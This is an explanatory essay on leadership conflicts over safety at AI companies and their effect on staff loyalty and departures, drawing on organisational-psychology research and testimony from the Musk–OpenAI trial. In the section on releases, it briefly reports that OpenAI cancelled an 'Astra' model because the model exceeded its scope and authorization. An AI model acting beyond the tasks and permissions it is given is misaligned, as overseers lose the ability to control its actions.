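# How leadership conflicts over safety affect staff loyalty and departures in AI companies

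## Mission, money and the people AI companies hire

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop many of the most capable commercial AI models. All three told their early recruits that the work served a public purpose. They argued, roughly, that powerful AI was coming, that it could do great good or great harm, and that careful people should be among the first to build it. Building it has cost far more than OpenAI's founders expected. The money came from investors and large technology companies, who want products and revenue. The companies' leaders have argued, sometimes in public and once in court, over how cautious they can be. Employees follow those arguments closely. Many joined for the public purpose, and rival companies are eager to hire them.

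### Purpose and pay

DeepMind, the first of these companies, started in London in 2010 with the aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve other problems. It raised money from outside investors until its founders sold it to Google in 2014. Google now owns it outright and pays for its computing, so DeepMind no longer has to seek investors, but it depends on a parent company with products to sell and defend. The sale also helped lead to the creation of a rival, OpenAI. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, traced OpenAI's origins partly to Elon Musk's worry that Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had just bought DeepMind, was cavalier about the dangers of AI.

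OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its founding statement also served as a job advertisement. OpenAI (2015) described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", encouraged staff to publish, and said of its goal and structure, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

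That forecast did not last. Training a large model means running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and OpenAI's researchers had found that the most dramatic systems used the most computing power. OpenAI set up a profit-making company in March 2019 and said it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and "attracting and retaining talented people" (OpenAI, 2019). Staffing was therefore part of the reason it turned to investors. A nonprofit has no shares to give employees, but the new company could offer them "startup-like equity". Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July. In October, Altman told a conference that even the largest nonprofit fundraising ever would probably fall short of what OpenAI needed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019).

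Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 to found Anthropic. Its leaders argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that good safety research requires building frontier models, the most capable of their time, and that commercial success helps pay for them. An employee who accepts this argument cannot treat a product launch as proof that safety concerns were overruled.

The sums involved are now far larger than the $1 billion that donors promised OpenAI in 2015. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put the money raised at $141 billion and the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The 2015 pledge would cover about an eighth of one percent of those commitments.

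Company statements are better evidence of what recruits were told than of why they accepted, and individual accounts help a little in explaining their reasons. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and resigned the same year. According to The State of AI, a news site relaying his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he thought the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were advancing. His reasons can't represent those of thousands of people, but they show that a reputation for safety can attract someone and then become the standard by which that person judges the company.

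### Two structures for protecting a mission

In 2019, OpenAI created a company that answered to the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Everyone who joined or invested signed papers, with a large purple box at the top, accepting that the duty to OpenAI's Charter (its published principles) came first, even at the expense of their own stake. When they announced the company, the founders wrote that they would focus exclusively on new technology and not on commercial products, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

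The cap no longer applies under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, which is described in *Our structure*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and appoints all its directors. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47% in ordinary stock that rises with the company's value. Many employees therefore have a direct financial interest in the company's commercial success, whatever they think of the mission.

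OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, as is Anthropic. Directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), a talk from STVP, a Stanford entrepreneurship program, an Anthropic speaker said this legal form would offer some protection against a shareholder lawsuit if the company held back a future model because it doubted the model was safe.

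The legal form lets a company weigh the public interest but doesn't oblige it to give that interest much weight, and Anthropic's founders thought it insufficient by itself. They added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust will elect a majority of the board, while a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Employees will receive a special class of shares with votes on a few questions. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would give Anthropic's staff a formal say that few employees have. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes if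 the public benefit becomes costly.

### What leaders fight about

A leadership conflict is a disagreement among executives, founders or directors over goals, trust in a person, or who decides. In AI companies, conflicts over goals often concern a safety commitment, which is a stated promise to spend resources on safety, follow a procedure, or stop or delay work if someone finds a risk. Commercialization, the shift of people, computing power and deadlines toward products and revenue, puts pressure on these commitments. Leaders who agree on goals may still doubt that a colleague is honest. Even leaders who trust one another may fight over who appoints the board or makes the final decision on a release.

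Musk's long quarrel with OpenAI has involved money, control, mission and trust. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the founders, including Musk, had decided they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and money. Musk wanted control of it, but the others refused. He left the board in February 2018. At the 2026 trial, his lawyers argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned the nonprofit mission to enrich themselves. They also asked Altman on the stand whether he always told the truth. He replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk was power-hungry and trying to damage a competitor. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported that a jury rejected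 the suit in May 2026.

Disputes over goals mix with disputes over control partly because whoever controls the board can settle an argument about goals. Distrust also leads people to seek control, since a director who doubts an executive's promises will want a veto instead of another promise. People who want to be in charge have a tactical reason to say they are defending the mission, because that wins more support, though they may sincerely believe they are.

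Staff usually see a leadership fight from outside and have to guess what it is about. The guess matters because a dispute over goals puts some safety commitments at risk, whereas a pure contest for control could leave them all in place whoever wins. Altman testified that Musk's departure had lifted the morale of employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach. Altman was a defendant recalling events from eight years earlier, so his account should be treated with some caution, but it suggests that employees also react to how a leader treats people.

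### Employee alignment and attrition

Employee alignment is the degree to which staff share and act on the organization's stated goals. It differs from AI alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. The shared term can be confusing. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI used "aligned" to describe AI systems, investors and other organizations with which it might merge.

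Under this definition, sharing the organization's stated goals is different from agreeing with its current leaders. An engineer who resigns because the company has dropped a safety commitment may be more faithful to the stated goals than the executive who accepts the resignation. The difference is sharpest when leaders themselves disagree about what the organization is for. People can also share a goal without acting on it, as when a researcher believes in caution but says nothing in the meeting.

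Attrition is the loss of staff over time, here mainly through people choosing to leave. A raw count of departures is a poor measure of employee alignment, because people also leave to take a better offer, start a company or rest. A company hiring quickly can also lose most of an important team while its total headcount grows.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for how people respond when an organization they depend on gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches brands or an employee resigns. Voice means objecting in the hope of change, such as by complaining to a manager or writing an open letter. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people who could leave stay longer and speak up in the meantime.

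Hirschman saw that easy exit can weaken voice. He compared the two to a hydraulic system, in which pressure that escapes through exit is no longer there to drive complaint. When dissatisfied parents move their children from a public school to a private one, the school loses the people most likely to demand improvement, and its officials may welcome the drop in complaints. A safety team could similarly lose the researchers who worry most if they can find good work elsewhere, leaving fewer people to object in meetings.

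Later political scientists reached nearly the opposite conclusion. William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published a formal model in 2017 in which a government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, complain or put up with it. The government gives way to a complaint only if the citizen could realistically leave and losing them would hurt it more than conceding. Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market and could take its capital abroad, so even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low.

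*Taking Voice Seriously*, a critique of that model, allows for both ideas. People have leverage as individuals when leaving is easy, and they have a reason to organize when leaving is hard, because they are stuck with the problem and with each other. The trouble arises between these extremes, when discontented people can leave but not in a way that forces anyone to respond.

AI researchers can mostly leave easily, at least as far as finding another job goes. The model's other condition, that those in charge must need the person who might leave, is more doubtful. A company in a hurry to release a product may badly need the engineers who train its models but have less need of the colleagues who want more testing. If so, its leaders will take a threat to resign much more seriously when it comes from the engineers.

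The political theorist Brian Barry pointed out in 1974 that leaving and speaking out are separate decisions. People can speak out when they resign, as several AI researchers have, or stay and keep quiet. Barry also thought Hirschman's idea of loyalty was so loose that it could explain almost any outcome. That criticism has some force here, because an employee who stays and says nothing may be devoted to the company, indifferent to the dispute, or waiting for shares.

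### From a dispute to a changed company

A quarrel among a handful of leaders can alter a whole company through a sequence of steps:

1. Leaders disagree over goals, over a colleague's trustworthiness, or over control.
2. Staff see a signal, such as a reassigned team, a hurried release or an executive's sudden departure.
3. They infer what it means, usually without knowing what the leaders said to one another.
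4. Each person decides whether to stay quiet, object or leave.
5. Colleagues respond. One signs a letter because a friend did, another starts returning recruiters' calls.
6. The workforce changes, since the people who leave tend to differ in their views from those who stay, and new recruits arrive knowing how the dispute ended.
7. The leaders' bargaining power changes. An executive whom most of the staff would follow out of the door can defy a board, as Altman's return in November 2023 showed, while one whose critics have all resigned will meet less resistance next time.

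The last step shapes the next dispute. The sequence can also stop at any step, because leaders may keep a dispute secret, or staff may misread it or decide that it does not concern them. So a resignation that follows a dispute is weak evidence that the dispute caused it. The evidence is stronger when the person gave reasons at the time, and stronger still when colleagues with the same position and job offers left at a different rate because they interpreted the dispute differently.

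### Timeline

- **December 2015:** Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **February 2018:** Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI creates a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control.
- **December 2020:** Dario and Daniela Amodei leave OpenAI to found Anthropic.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman as chief executive and takes him back within days.
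- **October 2025:** OpenAI's business becomes a public benefit corporation, still under the nonprofit's control.
- **May 2026:** A jury rejects Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic files to sell shares to the public.

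## How staff see which side of a dispute is winning

A leadership conflict over safety can show up in a company's everyday decisions. The company may give one team more computing power and another less, promote someone, dissolve a safety group in a reorganization, release a model before its review, or drop a promise when it rewrites a policy. Any of these decisions can have an ordinary explanation, so employees look for patterns. Researchers have studied how people do this in factories, army units and hotels, and their findings help interpret the records of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

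### What workers learn when safety conflicts with speed

Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much safety counts when it conflicts with speed or output. In 1980 the organizational psychologist Dov Zohar published a 40-item questionnaire to measure it, which he had tested at 20 industrial organizations in Israel. Workers at the same company largely agreed with one another, and inspectors judged safety programs more effective at companies with higher scores. The score depended most on how workers saw management's attitude to safety and how relevant they thought safety was to production. Zohar also asked about the status of safety officers and whether safe conduct affected promotion, and an AI researcher could answer both questions about a laboratory.

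Almost every company has a policy that puts safety first, so workers learn little from it. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argued that workers look instead at what managers do when safety and output conflict. If a supervisor repeatedly tells workers to skip certain safety steps when production falls behind, workers conclude that the company rewards speed.

Zohar and Luria surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 groups at 36 manufacturing plants. The workers rated top management and their own supervisor separately. Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random moments to record how safely people worked, and a senior inspector audited each plant. Plants where workers rated top management higher did better in the audits, with a correlation of 0.46. Groups that rated their supervisor higher worked more safely, with a correlation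 of 0.38, which means these ratings accounted for about 14% of the variation in safe behavior between groups.

Top management affected behavior only through the climate in each work group. A researcher at an AI company may likewise learn more from a team leader's reaction to a missed deadline than from the chief executive's speeches, and two teams may form different views of the same company.

In the survey, workers who gave managers high marks for talking about safety also gave them high marks for acting on it, so consistently that Zohar and Luria combined the answers into one score. The survey therefore can't show that actions count for more than words. Their earlier study of army units is more helpful. Soldiers rated the safety climate higher when their commanders more often chose safety over the mission in cases where the two conflicted, and their ratings agreed more closely when those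 choices were more consistent.

In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) randomly assigned 26 supervisors at a company that builds large metal structures to a feedback group or a control group, with 13 in each. Students phoned workers during the day and asked what their supervisor had seemed to care about in their last conversation. Supervisors in the feedback group saw charts of the answers in two short sessions, six weeks apart, and set themselves goals. Their workers' safety climate score rose from 3.32 to 3.93 on a five-point scale, while the control group's rose from 3.19 to 3.29. Outside auditors, who did not know which group each team was in, raised their scores for the feedback group from 6.01 to 7.79 out of 10 and slightly lowered their scores for the control group. The experiment covered only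 one company, but it suggests that everyday talk can change workers' beliefs when it deals with the trade-off they face that day.

Deadlines make these beliefs more important. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* found that heavy workloads were associated with riskier behavior, especially in organizations that pressed hard for production. The association was weaker where the safety climate was good.

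It is unclear how far this applies to AI companies. A factory worker can see an unguarded machine and may be injured by it. The harms that worry AI safety researchers would fall mostly on people outside the company, perhaps years later, and experts disagree about how likely they are. AI staff therefore have less direct evidence of whether safety work is adequate, so they may rely more on budgets and reorganizations as clues, and may disagree more about what those clues mean.

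### Whether leaders do what they say

Behavioral integrity is how closely employees think a leader's words and actions match. *Behavioral Integrity* (Simons, 2002) introduced the term and particularly emphasized keeping promises. Behavioral integrity is different from being ethical. An executive who openly puts speed first and acts accordingly has more of it than one who promises generous support for safety research and delivers half, even though the second executive's company may be doing more for safety.

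Simons and colleagues (2015), in *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers*, pooled the existing studies of behavioral integrity, the match between a leader's words and actions. Behavioral integrity was more strongly linked to trust, job performance and voluntary help at work than moral integrity was. It was also more strongly linked to commitment and voluntary help than breach of the psychological contract, meaning an employee's sense that the employer has not given what it owed. Simons and colleagues suggested that employees also get clearer instructions when words and actions match, and their statistical model was consistent with this. An earlier analysis of 12 studies found an average correlation of 0.48 between behavioral integrity and attitudes such as job satisfaction and commitment. But most of this research relies on surveys, and an employee who is unhappy for some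 other reason may rate the boss poorly on everything.

Simons, Friedman, Liu and McLean Parks (2007) thought that some groups of employees may pay closer attention than others to whether managers keep their word. In their survey of 1,944 employees at 107 hotels, Black employees rated their managers' behavioral integrity lower than other employees did, and this difference helped to explain their lower trust and commitment. People who joined an AI company to work on safety have an obvious reason to pay close attention to promises about safety, but a hotel survey can't show whether they do.

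### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years. This safety commitment was unusually specific, so staff could check whether OpenAI kept it.

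The team never came close to that share, according to six people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got a much smaller amount from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The shortage held back the team's more ambitious projects, though the team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

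The promise was less exact than it looked. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could not have broken the promise within ten months. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. These readings might hold up legally, but researchers waiting for chips would probably find them less persuasive.

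The leadership conflict's role in the team's shortage of chips is less clear. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Five sources told Kahn that the team's problems then got worse, and sources also said it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be right if the team was already short of chips and losing Sutskever made the shortage worse.

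OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. After Leike resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly about computing power, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They favored rigorous testing of models under development over theories about how to control future ones. That is a defensible view of how to make AI safe, but it did not explain the shortfall in computing power. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or shares, but all of them agreed that the team had received far less than 20%.

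### When a safety team closes

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team within days of its leaders' departures and told its roughly 25 remaining members that it would reassign them. Goldman (2024) reported in *Fortune* that the company was folding their work into its broader research. OpenAI presented this as an alternative to keeping safety researchers separate from other staff. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who sit with product engineers may see a model earlier and have more influence on its design, but they lose a separate budget and a leader whose job is to argue for it.

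In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of work). According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, the team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist and the rest joined other teams. In its statement, OpenAI praised the departing team leader, Miles Brundage, for his plans to do independent research, but did not say why it closed the team. Meyer noted that OpenAI had been hiring senior policy staff who took over parts of Brundage's job, as often happens to early employees of fast-growing technology companies.

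Two members of this team drew different conclusions. Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, but he still encouraged people to work there if they took their influence on its culture seriously. Rosie Campbell found no other job at OpenAI that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness at the trial of his lawsuit, where she testified that the company would find it hard to achieve its mission without that work (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had also noticed the company's growing focus on products and worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. Under cross-examination, she accepted that building AGI probably required a lot of money.

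OpenAI closed a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. It had created the team in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team's six or seven members moved to other work and that its leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganization.

Three closures in under two years look like the kind of repeated pattern that Zohar and Luria's factory workers drew conclusions from. To judge how much the pattern means, an outsider would need to know how often OpenAI closed teams unrelated to safety, and whether the reassigned researchers kept doing the same work. Staff can find this out more easily, for example by asking a former member of the Superalignment team what she is working on now.

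### Releases and the review board

Staff can disagree about what budgets and organization charts show, but a skipped review is easier to recognize. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board is an internal group that examines risky releases before they reach the public. Campbell testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). She objected more to the skipped procedure than to any harm from that model.

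Microsoft had already given its own account in June 2024, when the *New York Times* asked about the Indian tests. A spokesman first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company then confirmed that it had mixed results from an early version of the model into Bing for a small number of users. It said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. Because Microsoft ran the tests, they are weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders chose speed over safety. They more strongly suggest that the board could not yet rely on a powerful partner to wait for its approval.

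A second dispute over the board involved OpenAI's executives. Murati testified by video that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to a summary of the testimony by the news site AI Directory. Altman told the court he disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

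A company can follow all its safety procedures and still allow little time for them. OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its 2024 launch, according to sources Meyer cited. Nine days might be enough for a small update to a familiar model, but staff testing a powerful new one could reasonably conclude that the launch date mattered more than their findings.

OpenAI has also sent the opposite signal. In September 2026 it abandoned the release of a new model in its Astra series because, it said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Giving up a release costs a company far more than publishing a policy does, so employees have more reason to believe the signal. However, a model that goes beyond the tasks and permissions people give it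 is also a bad product, so staff could have learned more about OpenAI's priorities from the decision if customers had been eager to buy the model anyway.

### Disputes over the work and disputes between people

Researchers distinguish between task conflict, in which leaders disagree about how to do the work, and relationship conflict, in which they dislike and distrust each other. Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart pooled the available studies in 2003 and found that both were linked to worse team performance. In 2012, Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn pooled 116 studies of nearly 9,000 groups. Relationship conflict was still linked to worse performance, but task conflict had no clear overall effect. Its link with performance was more favorable in top management teams and in groups that disagreed about work without personal hostility.

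Trust helps keep disagreements about work separate from personal conflict. Simons and Randall Peterson studied 70 top management teams in 2000 and found that the two were much more likely to occur together when team members distrusted one another. A trusted colleague can oppose a launch date without others suspecting a hidden motive.

Sworn testimony suggests that OpenAI's executives had lost much of that trust by 2023. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that year that described Altman as pitting executives against one another. In it, he also alleged a "consistent pattern of lying" that was reducing trust and productivity at the company, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. Murati testified that Altman told different people different things and undermined her, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Particle.news also reports that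 she blamed Altman for a chaotic workplace, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said Musk created chaos among executives. The Particle.news version is more likely because Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, the year Musk left its board.

Altman denies being dishonest. Both witnesses, Sutskever and Murati, supported his return in 2023, and each said they did so out of fear that the company would fall apart. They later criticized him, so neither fits neatly into a camp for or against him. Their criticism suggests that arguments about safety at OpenAI had become hard to separate from arguments about who was telling the truth.

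There is little direct evidence on whether conflict among leaders spreads to their staff. In the closest research, which is on cooperation, Anneloes Raes, Heike Bruch and Simon de Jong found in 2013 that employees were more satisfied and less inclined to leave where top managers shared information and made decisions together. That does not show what happens when executives fight over safety, and well-run companies may simply have both cooperative leaders and contented staff.

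One account from the trial described conflict spreading from leaders to staff. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which other people were copying his dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice reported. She was repeating what others had told the board, and she had her own vote to defend. Disputes also moved from staff up to leaders. According to Meyer, Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Those researchers would have learned a good deal from her decisions, even if they had never heard of Sutskever's memo.

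### DeepMind turns toward products

In a dispute that most outsiders missed, DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence from Google, their parent company, partly because they did not want one company to control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that May.

The result became easier to see in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, took charge of the combined group. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that combining their researchers and computing power would speed up progress. The new group's central project was Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. Hassabis had lost the argument for independence but gained control of far more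 people and chips. A researcher could therefore see the merger as a defeat for his original plan for DeepMind or as a promotion for him.

DeepMind's new publishing rules affected its researchers directly, because scientists depend on publications for their careers. The company had built its reputation on openly published work. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* reported that it now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required more staff to approve them. Current and former researchers said the company was reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. They also said teams working on Gemini had priority for data and computing power. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and that its new policies preserved researchers'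 ability to do so.

Holding back research can be a safety measure, since a paper may help people build something dangerous. But concern about misuse would not explain a reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons with competitors, so that part of the researchers' account suggests commercial motives.

In February 2025 Google also removed from its AI Principles a public promise not to pursue certain applications, including weapons. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. Employees who had joined because of that promise now saw Hassabis, one of the founders who had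 asked for it, defending the new policy.

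## What a broken promise about the mission does to loyalty

An engineer who joined DeepMind in 2019 could have read Google's promise not to build AI for weapons and taken the job partly because of it. Her employment contract would almost certainly not have mentioned weapons, so Google probably broke no legal agreement with her when it dropped the promise in 2025, but she might still feel that it had broken its word. Organizational psychologists use the term "psychological contract" for an employee's unwritten understanding of what her employer owes her. They have studied for decades what employees do when they think an employer has broken one, though most of that research is about promises of pay, support and job security.

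### An agreement in one person's mind

Chris Argyris coined the term "psychological contract" in 1960 for an unspoken understanding between factory workers and their foreman. The workers would produce more and complain less in return for acceptable wages and secure jobs. Denise Rousseau changed the meaning in 1989, as Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall explain in *Psychological contracts* (2008). She defined it as one person's beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other. These obligations come from promises the person thinks the employer has made, in words or through its conduct, even if the employer doesn't agree that it made them.

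Newcomers adjust their beliefs about what their employer owes them as they settle in. Thomas and Anderson found in 1998 that army recruits moved toward the views of experienced soldiers within eight weeks. After that, the beliefs are hard to change. A researcher who joined OpenAI when it was a nonprofit may therefore hold it to promises that someone hired in 2026 has never heard of. Employees also tend to overestimate what they have given an employer and underestimate what their rewards cost it, so even sincere feelings of being let down are weak evidence that the company broke a promise.

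### From a shortfall to a sense of betrayal

Employees can decide that a company has broken a promise without feeling betrayed. *When employees feel betrayed* (Morrison and Robinson, 1997) uses "breach" for the judgment that the employer has failed to deliver and "violation" for the anger and feelings of betrayal that often follow.

Morrison and Robinson's model starts with a gap between what the employee expected and what the employer provided. Sometimes the employer knows that it made a promise and can't or won't keep it, which they called reneging. Sometimes the two sides understood the promise differently from the start. The employee is more likely to notice the gap if the promise mattered a great deal or if trust was already low. She then compares what each side has contributed, and is more likely to conclude that the employer has broken its side if she thinks she has kept her own. Finally,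 she asks why it happened and whether the company treated her fairly. Anger is most likely if she decides that the company could have kept its promise and chose not to.

OpenAI's promise of computing power, whose timing was unclear, shows why the reason for a shortfall matters. The Superalignment team was short of chips either way, but its members would have had much more reason for anger if managers had never intended to deliver the full 20% than if they had always planned to deliver most of it in the fourth year.

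The process can also stop before anyone concludes there has been a breach. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, was worried when it set up a profit-making company in 2019, because its nonprofit status had helped attract him. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article about his resignation five years later, quotes the reasons he gave at the time for changing his mind. He had looked into the details and found many safeguards for the mission. He was also reassured that so many colleagues had raised the same concern before him, which helped persuade him that OpenAI still cared about its purpose.

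### When other people bear the cost

In *Violations of principle* (2003), Jeffery Thompson and Stuart Bunderson extended the theory to people who take a job for the sake of a cause. They proposed that employers and employees exchange "ideological currency" as well as money and personal support. The employee works hard for the cause, and the employer owes a credible commitment to it in return. An ideological breach occurs when the employee judges that the employer has abandoned a cause it promised to serve.

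An employer can abandon a cause openly, or other interests can gradually displace it while the official mission stays the same. Jeffrey Wu, a lead author of the paper on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, left the company in July 2024 and later described a gradual shift to the news site Vox. He thought the original nonprofit had lost its power and "had its mission reinterpreted to be fully aligned with profit."

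An ideological breach mostly harms people outside the company. *Serving the cause when my organization does not* (Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that fails to promote public health. The community suffers, while the doctors continue to receive their salaries. The doctors may still take the failure personally, because serving patients is part of how they see themselves.

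Someone whose employer withholds a promised raise may get even by working less, but a doctor who works less because the hospital neglects its patients only makes things worse for them. Thompson and Bunderson therefore expected some employees to respond to a broken promise about the mission by trying harder, to "rectify the violation on moral grounds". A safety researcher in that position might argue with executives or do neglected work in her own time before considering resignation. This resembles Hirschman's loyalty, except that she is attached to the cause and may care much less about the company.

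Employees who believe in their company's mission may put up with poor treatment. Jones and Griep (2018), in *Ideological Psychological Contracts and Burnout*, describe meaningful work as a "double-edged sword", since people will make personal sacrifices to protect its purpose. An AI company could therefore probably ask more of a researcher who believes in its mission than of one who came for the salary. If the researcher who believed in the mission stops believing in it, a raise may do little to keep her.

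A weakness of the theory is that trying harder, protesting and leaving can all count as responses to an ideological breach, so it needs to explain who responds in which way. One plausible explanation is that people keep trying as long as they think they can still do some good where they are.

### What surveys of broken promises found

The largest body of evidence is about broken promises in general. *The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* (Zhao, Wayne and colleagues, 2007) pooled studies of eight outcomes and found that broken promises were related to seven of them, including trust, job satisfaction and performance. Employees who thought their employer had broken its promises were more likely to say they intended to leave, but the studies did not show that they left more often.

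QIC-WD's *Psychological Contract Breach* (2020), a research summary for child welfare agencies, describes the link between breach and intention to leave as moderate. The link was stronger for broken promises about personal support or a meaningful job than for those about pay. This may be relevant to AI companies, although a promise of meaningful work is made to the employee, not to the public.

A later analysis, *Economic Factors and Psychological Contract Breach* (Jayaweera and colleagues, 2020), did find a link with departures. It reported a correlation of 0.34 between breach and intention to leave, and 0.18 between breach and actually leaving. Zhao and colleagues had estimated the correlation with actually leaving at 0.06, with a margin of error that included zero. By the newer figures, breach accounts for about 12% of the variation in wanting to leave and 3% of the variation in leaving.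 Only six studies had recorded departures, and Jayaweera and colleagues noted that one of them used air force employees, who may not resemble the wider workforce.

Researchers have tested ideological breach much less often. In *Ideological currency in psychological contracts* (2011), Bal and Vink studied middle managers in Dutch education. Whether the employer had kept its promises about the cause helped explain how much these managers felt they owed their employer, even after accounting for whether it had kept its other promises.

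Deng and colleagues tested whether people respond to a broken promise about the mission by trying harder. They surveyed 362 doctors and nurses at a large public hospital in China three times, several weeks apart, and asked 129 supervisors to rate them. Staff who thought the hospital had neglected its medical mission brooded about it more, especially if being a doctor or nurse was a big part of their identity. Those who brooded more also thought more about their professional values, and staff who did that did slightly more for patients, for example by staying after hours.

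The effect through the whole chain was tiny. Even among staff who identified strongly with their profession, a one-point increase in perceived breach on a five-point scale was associated with an increase of 0.005 points in extra help for patients. Most staff perceived little breach, and the researchers did not record whether anyone left.

The most relevant test of departures is a 2025 survey by Nielsen, Sharma and Goering of people who had graduated from a university in the American Midwest and worked full time in many different occupations. *Impact, Interrupted* measured whether they thought their employer had met its obligations to its stated cause, as well as "thwarted prosocial impact", the belief that the employer limits how much good a person can do through the job. One survey statement was "My organization gets in the way of me making a larger impact".

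A year later, Nielsen and colleagues found out what had happened to 786 of the participants, of whom 114 had left by choice. People who felt thwarted were more likely to have left. The employer's record on its cause had no direct link with leaving once the researchers accounted for that feeling and people's conduct at work. But employees who thought their employer had neglected its cause slacked off more, and their coworkers said they spoke less favorably about it.

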